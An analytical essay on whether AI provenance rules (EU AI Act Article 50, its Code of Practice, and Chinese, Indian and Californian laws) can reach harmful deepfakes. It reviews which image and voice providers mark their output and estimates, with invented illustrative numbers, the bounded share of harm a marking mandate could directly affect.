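# How Much Harmful Synthetic Media Comes from Providers Who Would Comply with Provenance Rules

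## What provenance rules require and whom they bind

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. Most are harmless, such as a crowd scene in a film, a narrated audiobook or a portrait redone as an oil painting. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real or plausible person, place or event and could pass as authentic. Consumer services can now make one from a one-sentence prompt, a single photograph or a short voice recording. Three harms recur in arguments for regulating deepfakes.

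Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In the synthetic version, software removes the person's clothes from an ordinary photograph or puts their face into a pornographic scene. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI law in July, describes such material as sexual violence, in particular against women. Its prohibition covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. Realism refers to the face, voice or body. An image can still meet the definition if its setting is absurd or the body differs from the victim's own.

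Voice-cloning fraud uses a synthetic copy of a real person's voice to obtain money, passwords or access. The fraudster gives a voice system a sample of the person's speech and the words to say, then plays the result to a relative, a colleague or a bank. Some fraudsters send a recorded message, while others use the cloned voice live on a call, so the victim never has an audio file.

Election deepfakes falsely depict a candidate, an official or a campaign event, and people circulate them to influence how others vote or whether they vote. A typical example is a fake audio clip, released on the eve of an election, of a candidate confessing to wrongdoing. This category has the least clear boundaries of the three because satirists and the campaigns themselves use the same tools, so any count depends on whether it includes their work.

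A provenance mandate requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on everything their systems produce, so that software can later recognise it as synthetic. The mandate acts directly only on companies that obey it. Someone who runs a modified model on a home computer to make a fake nude image of a classmate will not add a mark, and the operator of a site built for that purpose has good reason not to. If a tenth of the cloned voices used in fraud came from compliant companies, even perfect marks that everyone checked could directly affect at most that tenth. This fraction, the coverage share, limits what a mandate can do directly, and it may differ greatly from one harm to another.

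### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks a commercial image generator for a photograph of a mayor taking an envelope of cash. After the model generates the image, the provider can mark it in two ways before sending it to the user.

Software first adds the watermark by shifting pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Some providers do this after the picture is generated, and others build the pattern into the generation process. A detector with the matching key later measures how closely the pixels follow the pattern. Suppose the pattern encodes a fixed string of 64 bits, and the detector reports a watermark whenever it reads at least 56 of them correctly. An unmarked photograph matches each bit by chance half the time, so if the bits are independent, the detector wrongly reports a watermark about once in 3.6 billion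 tries. A marked picture can lose eight bits to compression and still be detected. A lower threshold allows detection after heavier damage but produces more false alarms.

The software adds signed metadata second, because the metadata has to describe the finished pixels. It computes a hash of the image, a short number that changes if even one pixel does. It then writes a record stating that an AI system made the image, adds the hash, and signs the record with the provider's private cryptographic key. The record's format follows C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anyone can verify the signature with the provider's public key, and nobody can forge it without the private key.

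The user posts the picture. A viewer who doubts it saves a copy and submits it to a checking tool, which looks for the signed record, verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. A match shows that the signer vouched for exactly these pixels. Often, though, the site will have compressed the picture and dropped the record. The tool must then rely on the watermark, which is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels themselves. But each provider's watermark needs its own detector, so a viewer who does not know which generator made the picture would have to try them one by one.

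When both checks find nothing, the viewer learns little, because the photograph may be genuine, may have lost its marks, or may come from a tool that never applied any. How much an empty result should reassure the viewer depends on how much synthetic media is marked in the first place.

Forensic detectors need no mark, because they look for statistical traces that generators leave behind. The EU's technical code on marking, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026), left them optional. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, the experts who drafted it, did not consider these detectors mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

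### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detecting the marks does not comply. Together, the marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary edits. Feasibility is judged objectively, so a small company cannot use its own lack of engineers as an excuse, although the cost of implementation is taken into account.

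Article 50 requires that people receive the information no later than when they first encounter the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission's Guidelines define this as the moment when a person opens the detection tool to verify a file. This matters a good deal for the harms above because the provider must make it possible to check a file but doesn't have to warn viewers who never think to check.

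Article 50(2) has exceptions for assistive tools that do standard editing, for changes that do not substantially alter the input, and for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. These exceptions cover few of the uses at issue. The European Commission lists face replacement, changes to a person's body shape and realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the alterations that require marking. Unrecorded live content may go unmarked only if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to the content know that it is artificial. The target of a scam call does not know that the voice is cloned, so on a plain reading the company behind a live voice-changing tool could not rely on this exemption for such calls.

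Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority. A deployer who generates or manipulates a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The duty applies whether or not the deployer intends to deceive, and the legal definition of a deepfake also covers depictions of people and events that never existed but could have. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work.

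Breaches of either duty carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €30 million, while a voice-cloning business with a turnover of €1 million faces at most €30,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules only where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

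The rules have three key dates, which some published summaries confuse. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council gave providers of generative systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, so the grace period has only just ended. Deployers got no such extension for their labels, and nobody has to mark output generated before August. The third date, 2 February 2027, is the Code of Practice's deadline for watermark detectors that work across providers, and it applies only to signatories. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, wrongly presents it as a further deferral under Article 50(2). The Act itself has required interoperability from the start, where feasible.

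The status of the Guidelines has caused similar confusion. The July text replaced a consultation draft of May 2026, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, but summaries of the draft still circulate. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved only the content and deferred formal adoption until all the language versions existed. The Guidelines were to apply only from adoption. The page that now carries them, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and offers translations. It lists 20 July as the publication date and 5 November as the last update. Formal adoption therefore most likely came in early November 2026, though the page gives no separate date for it. The date matters little in practice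 because the Guidelines are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and the duties in Article 50 did not depend on the Guidelines being adopted.

### Two layers of marking

The Act does not name a technique, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the Code as adequate, so signing it is the easiest way to show compliance. Around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Companies that do not sign have to justify their own methods to the authorities and can expect more requests for information.

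Bontcheva and colleagues assume that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. Signatories must therefore apply at least two layers to images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. One layer is enough for plain text, which cannot carry metadata, and for systems built into a physical product that their output cannot leave, such as a car's navigation unit. Providers may also keep fingerprints of their output (condensed descriptions that allow a later match), but these cannot replace the two layers. Providers may use a different technique, even a single one, if they can prove that it performs at least as well.

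Every mark must have a detector that the general public can use wherever they may encounter the content. Detection must be free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. They may never charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also remove the need, described above, for viewers to try one detector after another. They can do this through a common access method that routes each query to the right detector, a readable "signpost" in the file that shows which detector to use, a single detector shared by a consortium, or something equivalent.

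The metadata must record only that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage signatories to add the name of the system, the company and the time of creation. In practice, a marked file will often reveal which tool made it, because a signature usually identifies its signer and a watermark that only one company's detector can read identifies its source, but the file will not normally reveal who used the tool. The European Commission considers that marking concerns how content was made, and that providers should not process information about its creator for this purpose.

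### Who falls inside the perimeter

Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name, whether paid or free. This applies wherever the provider is based, so a company that runs an image generator from outside the EU but offers it to people inside must still mark its output. If a foreign system has not been placed on the EU market, the European Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of its output in the Union should not by itself bring its provider under the duty. A company that retrains someone else's system and offers the result under its own brand also becomes a provider.

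The duty applies to AI systems, and a model alone is not a system. Model weights are a file of numbers that becomes part of a system when someone adds software that takes a request and returns a picture or a voice. According to the European Commission, Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and those who release free and open-source components, including models, are not covered unless the component is itself a system. The Commission encourages them to build marking into the model, as do Bontcheva and colleagues, but Article 50 does not require it. For the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking may form part of the risk mitigation that a different article requires.

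The Act releases free and open-source systems from many of its rules but expressly keeps Article 50 in force for them. A developer who publishes a complete image generator, including its interface, must apply the same marks as a company that sells one. So must a business that downloads open weights and runs them behind a website. It is less clear when a bundle of weights and scripts becomes a system, and the Guidelines give no examples that settle this. The Code makes some allowances for open-source systems, even complete ones. Most signatories' terms of use must forbid removing metadata marks, but signatories who publish under open licences need only alert users to good practice in the documentation. The Code also relaxes its rules on protecting the signing key when a system runs locally and the key cannot be hidden from its user.

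The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people engaged in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. The provider's duty still applies, so a person who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card does not have to label it visibly, but the company whose tool made it must mark the file. Users lose the exemption if they regularly benefit economically from the activity. By that test, a fraudster who makes a living from cloned voices is a deployer and has a formal duty to disclose that the voices are artificial.

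Under these rules, Article 50 may place no duty on anyone in the chain when a person downloads bare weights, assembles the remaining software at home and makes a deepfake for private reasons. That person may well be committing a crime under other laws, and a label would not change that, since the European Commission says explicitly that marks and labels have no bearing on whether content is legal. The AI Act's ban on systems that produce NCII, in force since 2 December 2026, is separate from the marking duty.

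Platforms that only host or transmit other people's content are not deployers either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content, but Article 50 does not compel them to. The largest platforms face pressure from the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law that requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks such as election disinformation, and marks can help them do this.

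### China, India and California

Other jurisdictions also apply their marking rules to platforms. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies that offer generative services to the public to put visible labels on content that might mislead, and to write a hidden label with the provider's name or code into the file's metadata. Watermarks are optional. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label a post as synthetic if they find the hidden label, as possibly synthetic if only the user has declared it, and as suspected synthetic if their own systems find traces of generation. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check how those apps label it. The Measures also forbid anyone, including private individuals, from maliciously removing or forging labels.

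India took a similar approach by amending its rules for online intermediaries, effective 20 February 2026. Services that let users create synthetic content must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a comparable mark with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the upload if it is synthetic. A company that knowingly neglects these duties risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which may be a more serious threat to a big platform than a fine.

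California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, so it does not cover a small voice-cloning or face-swapping service that Article 50 would. Providers above the threshold must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, most of which the EU's Code only encourages. An amendment of October 2025, AB 853, moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and extended the law to platforms, download sites and device makers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data, show users that it exists and, where feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it. From the same day, websites that offer model weights or source code for download may not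 knowingly make available a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures, which brings California closer than Article 50 to regulating open-weight models. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must ensure that their new devices embed provenance data in authentic recordings by default.

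## Which providers would comply

Article 50 imposes the same duty on OpenAI and the operator of an undressing site if both offer their systems in the EU, so being subject to it does not indicate which providers would comply. Three kinds of evidence can help identify them: marks in the files a provider's system produces, the provider's statements about marking, and its signature on the EU's Code of Practice. Tests of actual files deserve the most weight, and a signature deserves the least because a company can sign before its marks work.

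### Four groups of tools

A marking provider is a company that marks its output, or has committed to, and would comply with a mandate. OpenAI is a clear example. It began attaching C2PA metadata in 2024. In *Advancing content provenance*, it announced that its images would also carry SynthID, Google's watermark, and previewed a public tool for checking them.

A non-marking commercial provider is an ordinary business that the law can reach but that does not reliably mark its output. Many small image apps fit this description. A mandate could change these providers' behaviour most, because they could lose customers, bank accounts and app-store listings.

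People can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or modify the model on their own hardware. No company handles the model's output before the user gets it, so the user decides whether it carries a provenance mark.

A purpose-built abuse tool is a service or custom pipeline made for abuse, such as a site that undresses people in photographs. Its operator is unlikely to obey a marking rule while breaking more serious laws.

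Tools in different groups can use the same model, so a tool's group depends on who runs it and what they offer it for. A person who runs a general image model at home belongs in the open-weight group, while a website that uses the same model to make fake nude images of people is an abuse tool. A general face-swapping app remains a commercial provider even if some customers misuse it. Apps that advertise an innocent use but earn their money from nude images are hard to classify.

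### Marks in actual files

The best baseline dates from before the marking duty applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own models, 30 were top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten were popular models and demos on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

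The researchers generated at least two images with each system on its standard settings, including one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake. The deepfake showed Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or a flood in Maastricht if the system refused to depict Trump. The researchers then searched the documentation and any public code for mentions of marking, inspected each file's metadata, and ran the C2PA checker and the two watermark detectors they could obtain.

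They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Their results for individual systems give this breakdown:

| Type of system | Tested | Marked at least some images | Marked consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Apps and sites using another company's model openly | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and demos on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Apps and sites that did not disclose their model | 15 | 3 | 2 |
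| All | 50 | 19 | 14 |

Most large companies with their own models marked their images, but most other providers did not. Five systems marked only some of their images, so only 28% of systems marked them consistently. Many of the marks were also weak. Six systems used only ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can delete, and only Google's Gemini combined metadata with a watermark that the researchers could detect.

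Visible labels were rarer, appearing on images from nine systems (18%). Five of the nine let users switch the label off or pay to remove it, so four systems (8%) always applied one. None of the nine limited its label to deepfakes.

The 38% is a share of systems, regardless of how many people use them. ChatGPT counts as much as an obscure phone app, so the proportion of generated images with a mark was probably much higher. The count may also miss some marks, because a company can use a watermark without disclosing it. Some systems also had no download button, and saving an image another way can strip its metadata. The figure is an even worse estimate of the coverage share, because people who make abusive images may choose quite different tools from everyone else.

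The closest follow-up is a smaller test by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026, during the grace period for existing systems. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals. The other two, an image and a video from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

Five companies appear in both tests: OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Runway and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. All five marked their output both times, and four had strengthened their marks by 2026. Google and xAI had moved from ordinary metadata to a C2PA record that the public checker could verify, while OpenAI and Runway had added SynthID to their images.

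Even so, only four of the 17 files had both verifiable C2PA metadata and a detectable watermark, which is roughly what the Code calls for. Two came from Gemini, one from ChatGPT and one from Runway. A video from OpenAI's developer playground had the metadata but no detectable watermark. The image from Meta had only ordinary metadata. Meta has claimed to also use an invisible watermark, but Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig noted that the company had not shared a detector, so outsiders could not check.

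The fair comparison for the 2026 result of 88% is with the ten companies running their own models in the 2025 test, eight of which already marked their output, rather than with the 2025 result of 38%. The 2026 test covered well-known tools and left out the small apps and downloadable models that accounted for most of the gaps in 2025. Neither test covered audio. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a survey of policy and technique, describes marking by production models as limited but growing, and as most common for images, so the case for assuming compliance is weaker for cloned voices.

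### Who signed the Code

The European Commission listed 103 signatories of the Code's provider section as of its last update on 18 November 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. More specialised companies also signed, including Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models; Synthesia, which makes videos with synthetic presenters; and Resemble.ai, which clones voices.

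The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the market has signed. Signatories include Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, neither of which is a likely source of deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, developers of bare models and vendors of marking or detection tools can also sign, although Article 50(2) does not bind them.

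Signatories must accept every commitment in the provider section. Some had also changed their products, or say they had. Synthesia says its videos carry C2PA signals by default, and Resemble AI announced a default watermark in *The watermark can't be optional anymore so we made it the default*.

But a signature does not prove that the marks work. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the authorities still decide whether a signatory meets the law. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) observes that Article 50 does not require anyone independent of the vendor to audit the marks. WITNESS, a human rights group that took part in the working groups behind the Code, warned that leaving the most meaningful safeguards optional made the rules easier to sign than to enforce. A signatory can also withdraw by letter.

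xAI, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and Stability AI were all missing from the November list. Their absence is not a refusal to obey the law. The European Commission says expressly that not signing is not non-compliance, though a non-signatory may have to compare its own methods with the Code's measures. What is known about marking at these companies varies a good deal.

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech and voice cloning, has made the most detailed commitment. Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* announced that the company would add the SynthID watermark to speech generated by free users first, and to all its other audio within weeks. The company also uses C2PA metadata and offers the public a free detector. Its help page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* gave July 2026 as the date for extending the watermark to every subscription tier and product. The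 page also states that no audio from before June 2026 has the watermark, so the detector would miss a clip made in May.

Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, says in its transparency report that images, video and audio generated through its API (its paid connection for other companies' software) carry metadata sealed with its cryptographic certificate. It has hesitated over watermarks because some it tried degraded the images. It also reports that it has not built provenance into its openly released models. This falls short of its earlier pledge, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to include provenance by default in any image or video its models output.

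The evidence on Midjourney, an image generator, is older and thinner. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reported that Midjourney would use IPTC's metadata tag for AI-generated images. In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found metadata in Midjourney's output, but no C2PA record or watermark. Such marking would fall well short of the Code's two layers.

xAI is the reverse case, with good evidence from its files and little from the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, records "None found" for watermarking of xAI's images. Yet the Grok image and video that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated in September 2026 both had C2PA metadata.

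On this evidence, ElevenLabs, xAI and Stability AI's hosted services count as marking providers, and Midjourney probably does too. Adobe and Runway, also missing from the signatory list, count as well. Adobe says its apps attach C2PA metadata automatically when someone uses qualifying generative tools, and Runway's image in the September test had both layers. Luma, also absent from the list, was a non-marking commercial provider at the time of that test, though it may have changed its practice before the grace period ended on 2 December. Treating the signatory list as a list of compliant companies would misclassify most of these providers.

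### Marking output and refusing abusive requests

People often treat a provider that marks its output as a safe one, but marking and refusing are separate properties. Refusal prevents an abusive file from existing, usually because a filter rejects the user's prompt or blocks the finished picture. A company can do either without the other:

| | Tries to prevent abusive output | Does little to prevent it |
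|---|---|---|
| Marks its output | Stability AI's hosted services | Grok in the weeks before xAI tightened its safeguards in January 2026 |
| Does not mark its output | Stability AI's downloadable models, as released | A typical undressing site |

Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters on prompts and outputs in the company's hosted services, which also sign their files. The company removes unsafe images from the training data for models it develops alone. This doesn't make a model block any requests, but it gives the model less of the material it would need to produce sexual images. The protection is weaker than a filter on a hosted service because users can retrain the model on their own images.

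Users made sexual deepfakes with Grok, and French prosecutors were investigating sexual deepfakes on X, xAI's sister platform. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* reports that xAI put some features behind a paywall and said in January that it had improved its guardrails. The file tests of 2025 and September 2026, before and after this episode, both found marks in Grok's output. A mandate that asked only for machine-readable marks would have required little change at xAI.

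The two properties also together affect the coverage share. A marking provider that refuses nearly every abusive request adds very few marked files to the harmful total. If its filters fail, both the number of harmful files and the proportion that carry marks rise. A high coverage share can therefore be a sign of poor safeguards at marking companies, and a low share may partly reflect good ones.

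### When one company falls into two groups

Black Forest Labs signed the Code, and its *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* says that every image generated through its API carries C2PA metadata. The company also publishes the weights of some Flux models for anyone to download. Two Flux images can therefore look alike even though one came from a marking provider, through the API, and the other from an open-weight model running on a home computer.

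Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig report that Black Forest Labs and Stability AI both built an invisible watermark into some of their models, using a freely available software library. But they could not find that watermark in many of the products built on those models. FLUX.1-dev, a downloadable model from Black Forest Labs, produced unmarked images both in the test window on its Hugging Face page and in a separate demo on that site.

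Other companies that use Flux models differ in whether they mark images. In the same tests, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat used a Flux model and attached C2PA metadata to the result, but the researchers found no mark from a commercial website that also used Flux models. An investigator who knows only that a harmful image came from Flux therefore cannot tell whether it was made by a provider that marks its images, a careless business, a home user or an abuse site.

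A company's products can differ in the same way even when it runs all of them itself. In June 2026, ElevenLabs watermarked speech from its free users before it covered most of its paid services, and OpenAI's image in the September test had a watermark that its video lacked. The company's name is therefore often not enough to place a harmful file in the right group, and one also needs to know which service produced the file and when.

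## How to calculate the most a provenance mandate could reach

Call the coverage share C. A mandate would reach this ceiling only if every harmful file from a marking provider carried a mark that survived, someone checked each one in time, every check prevented the harm, and no offender changed tools. The expected direct effect, meaning the fraction of the harm that marks prevent, is therefore smaller:

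Direct effect = C × M × S × K × E × (1 − D)

- M is the probability that a marking provider's output carries a mark. It is below 1 if a company leaves some products unmarked, as ElevenLabs did while it extended its watermark to paying users.
- S is the probability that the mark survives compression, editing and deliberate removal until someone could check it.
- K is the probability that a person or a platform's software checks the file.
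- E is the probability that finding the mark prevents the harm. Warning labels, for example, have only a modest impact according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- D is displacement, the fraction of offenders using marking providers who move to unmarked tools because of the marks, so 1 − D is the fraction who do not switch.

The multiplication is exact if each factor describes only the cases that passed the earlier steps. K, for instance, would have to be the chance that someone checks a file whose mark has survived. But survival figures usually come from laboratory tests and checking figures from other sources, so multiplying them assumes that survival and checking are independent. Suppose 60% of marks survive and people check 30% of the files that were originally marked. If the two are independent, 18% of those files both keep their mark and get checked. The true figure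 could be anywhere from zero, if people check only files that have lost their marks, to 30%, if they check only files that still have them. I expect some positive relationship, because a platform that preserves signed metadata is more likely to read it.

The factors also need separate values for each medium. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports a small test in which watermarks survived routine edits far better in images than in audio.

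The formula compares output with marks to output without them. Many marking providers already mark voluntarily, so only the increase is due to the law. If 80% of their output carried marks before the mandate and 95% does afterwards, M for the law's contribution is 0.15.

### Bounding C when the tool is unknown

Investigators often cannot tell which tool made a harmful file, because many files reach them without a mark or any other usable trace. Let k be the fraction of all cases that they trace to marking providers, and u the fraction they cannot trace to any tool. Then

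C = k + u × r

where r is the unknown share of untraced cases that came from marking providers. If none did, r is 0 and C equals k. If all did, r is 1 and C equals k + u. Without further assumptions, C could lie anywhere between these two values.

The idea comes from the economist Charles Manski's work on partial identification, the study of what incomplete data can establish without strong assumptions. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) explains it with an example from a 1989 paper by Manski. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to see how many have found homes, but they cannot locate everyone. All of the missing people might have homes, or none might, so the share who found homes can only be given as a range as wide as the missing fraction. Molinari stresses that more data of the same kind does not narrow this range.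 Collecting ten times as many harmful files would not change the bounds on C if investigators still failed to trace the same proportion.

Calculating C from the traced cases alone assumes that the untraced cases resemble them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers this assumption rarely credible for data that researchers gather by passive observation. It is especially doubtful here because the tool used to make a file affects whether investigators can trace it. A surviving mark often identifies the provider, while a model run on a home computer leaves no company records. Providers that mark their files may therefore be over-represented among traced cases. They could instead be under-represented if police seized an abuse site's server and traced thousands of files to it at once.

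Someone who is confident that marking providers are over-represented among the traced cases can lower the upper bound by capping r at those providers' share of the traced cases. But stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". It therefore seems best to report the assumption-free range first, then any narrower range with the assumption behind it. Both ranges still require that the cases were traced correctly and that the whole collection is representative of the harm.

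### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 incidents, investigators trace 150 to marking providers and 450 to other tools, and the remaining 400 have no known tool. C is therefore between 15% and 55%. Dropping the untraced incidents would give 150 out of 600, or 25%, but that single figure does not reflect the uncertainty about the other 400. Capping r at 25%, as above, would narrow C to between 15% and 25%.

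Let M be 0.95, S 0.6, K 0.3 and E 0.5. The table follows the incidents through the formula at the two ends of the assumption-free range:

| Incidents out of 1,000 | No untraced case came from a marking provider | Every untraced case did |
|---|---|---|
| Came from marking providers | 150 | 550 |
| Carried a mark | 143 | 523 |
| Kept the mark | 86 | 314 |
| Received a check | 26 | 94 |
| Harm prevented if nobody switches tools | 13 | 47 |
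| Harm prevented if 40% switch | 8 | 28 |

A provenance mandate would directly affect about 1.3% to 4.7% of incidents if no offenders switched to providers that don't comply. If 40% of them switched (D = 0.4), that would fall to about 0.8% to 2.8%. Offenders would switch before making the file, but the calculation can account for this at any step because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

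The untraced cases alone account for the 3.7-fold difference between the two columns, which is slightly more than the gain from checking every file instead of 30%. Perfect marking would prevent at most two or three more incidents. These ranges assume that M, S, K and E are known and independent. If, for example, people checked only files that still had their marks, the top of the first range would rise from 4.7% to 7.8%.

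C can also change as companies respond to the law. Suppose 100 of the 450 incidents traced to other tools came from non-marking commercial providers, and the threat of fines persuaded all of them to comply. C would then rise to between 25% and 65%. An estimate of C should therefore list the companies assumed to comply.

A wide range can still be enough to choose between measures. If another measure cost the same and reliably prevented 6% of incidents, it would be better than the mandate at any point in the mandate's range of 1.3% to 4.7%. If it prevented 4%, either could turn out better. For such cases Manski favours the minimax-regret criterion, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Choosing the mandate could mean preventing up to 2.7 percentage points fewer incidents than the alternative, while choosing the other measure could mean preventing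 at most 0.7 points fewer, so the other measure is the better choice by this criterion.

A general objection to this kind of calculation is that multiplying enough fractions makes almost anything look negligible. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how, in 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at no more than 2%. Trump won the nomination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), attributes such errors chiefly to multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. He also warns that people's guesses drift towards the middle. Five guesses of 50% would give a direct effect of only 3% of C, whatever the true fractions were.

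The ceiling deserves more trust than the product because C requires no guesses about the later steps. Marks could also prevent harm without passing through every step. An offender who fears that a mark will lead back to their account might give up, even if nobody would ever have checked the file. The formula has no term for this. If marks led one in twenty offenders at marking providers to give up, and these offenders each caused a typical number of incidents, that alone would prevent between 0.75% and 2.75% of the incidents in the example, about as much as the whole chain does when 40% switch tools.

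### Incidents, files, victims, money or views

The example counts incidents, but C could also be calculated for files, victims, money lost or views, and it may be very different for each. Ordinary fraud statistics show how much the unit can matter. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, with reported losses of $216 million. Investment fraud drew only 72,984 complaints, but reported losses were $8.6 billion.

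Losses are similarly uneven across complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, investment fraud made up 19% of these complaints (4,356 of 22,364) but 71% of the losses ($632 million). These complaints also cover uses of AI such as chatbot scripts, so the figures do not measure synthetic media alone.

One large case can reverse a ranking of tools. In an invented set of ten voice-cloning frauds, criminals used marking providers in eight and stole $3,000 each time. They used open-weight models in the other two, stealing $3,000 in one and $973,000 in the other. Marking providers rank first by incident, with C at 80%, but open-weight models rank first by money lost, with C at 2.4%. If investigators never learned which tool was used in the largest fraud, C would be between 80% and 90% by incident but between 2.4% and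 99.7% by money lost.

A viral file can also make C higher by view than by file. If nine election deepfakes from tools that don't mark their output get 1,000 views each, and one from a provider that does gets 991,000, C is 10% by file and 99% by view.

For NCII, the number of victims is usually the most informative unit, because an offender can generate hundreds of images of one person, and stopping a few of them may do little for that person. Fraud should be measured in both incidents and money, to capture how many people criminals defraud and how much they take. Views are the best unit for election deepfakes, although they measure exposure and not whether anyone changed their vote.

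The other factors must use the same unit as C. If the unit is views, E has to reflect when the check happens. A fact-checker who finds a watermark after 900,000 of a clip's million views can prevent at most a tenth of the exposure. S may change too, because people copy and compress a viral file more often, which makes the mark more likely to be lost.

### Benefits and costs outside the formula

The formula counts only the harm that marking harmful files prevents, but marking harmless files can be useful too. *AI Watermarking* lists plagiarism and the training of new models on AI output among the problems that create demand for marks. A developer who wanted to train only on human-made pictures could use the marks to filter out synthetic ones, most of which have nothing to do with abuse.

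Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, propose using watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a platform carries, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track disease in a town. This can work with weak watermarks, because it requires a reliable total rather than a reliable classification of each file. A music service could use it to see how quickly synthetic songs were displacing human ones. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement would miss content from providers who do not comply and content stripped of its watermarks. These gaps may be large for the harms considered here, so a platform's count of watermarked deepfakes would be a poor guide to the total.

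Authenticating real recordings is a separate benefit that does not depend on which tools offenders choose. If a camera signs a video while recording, a journalist can cite the signature as evidence that the video is real after a politician dismisses it as a deepfake. California's requirement for recording devices from 2028 is aimed at this use. Viewers could treat a missing signature as suspicious only if nearly all genuine recordings carried one. Susser and colleagues point out that this would require infrastructure for preserving and reading the metadata across many sites.

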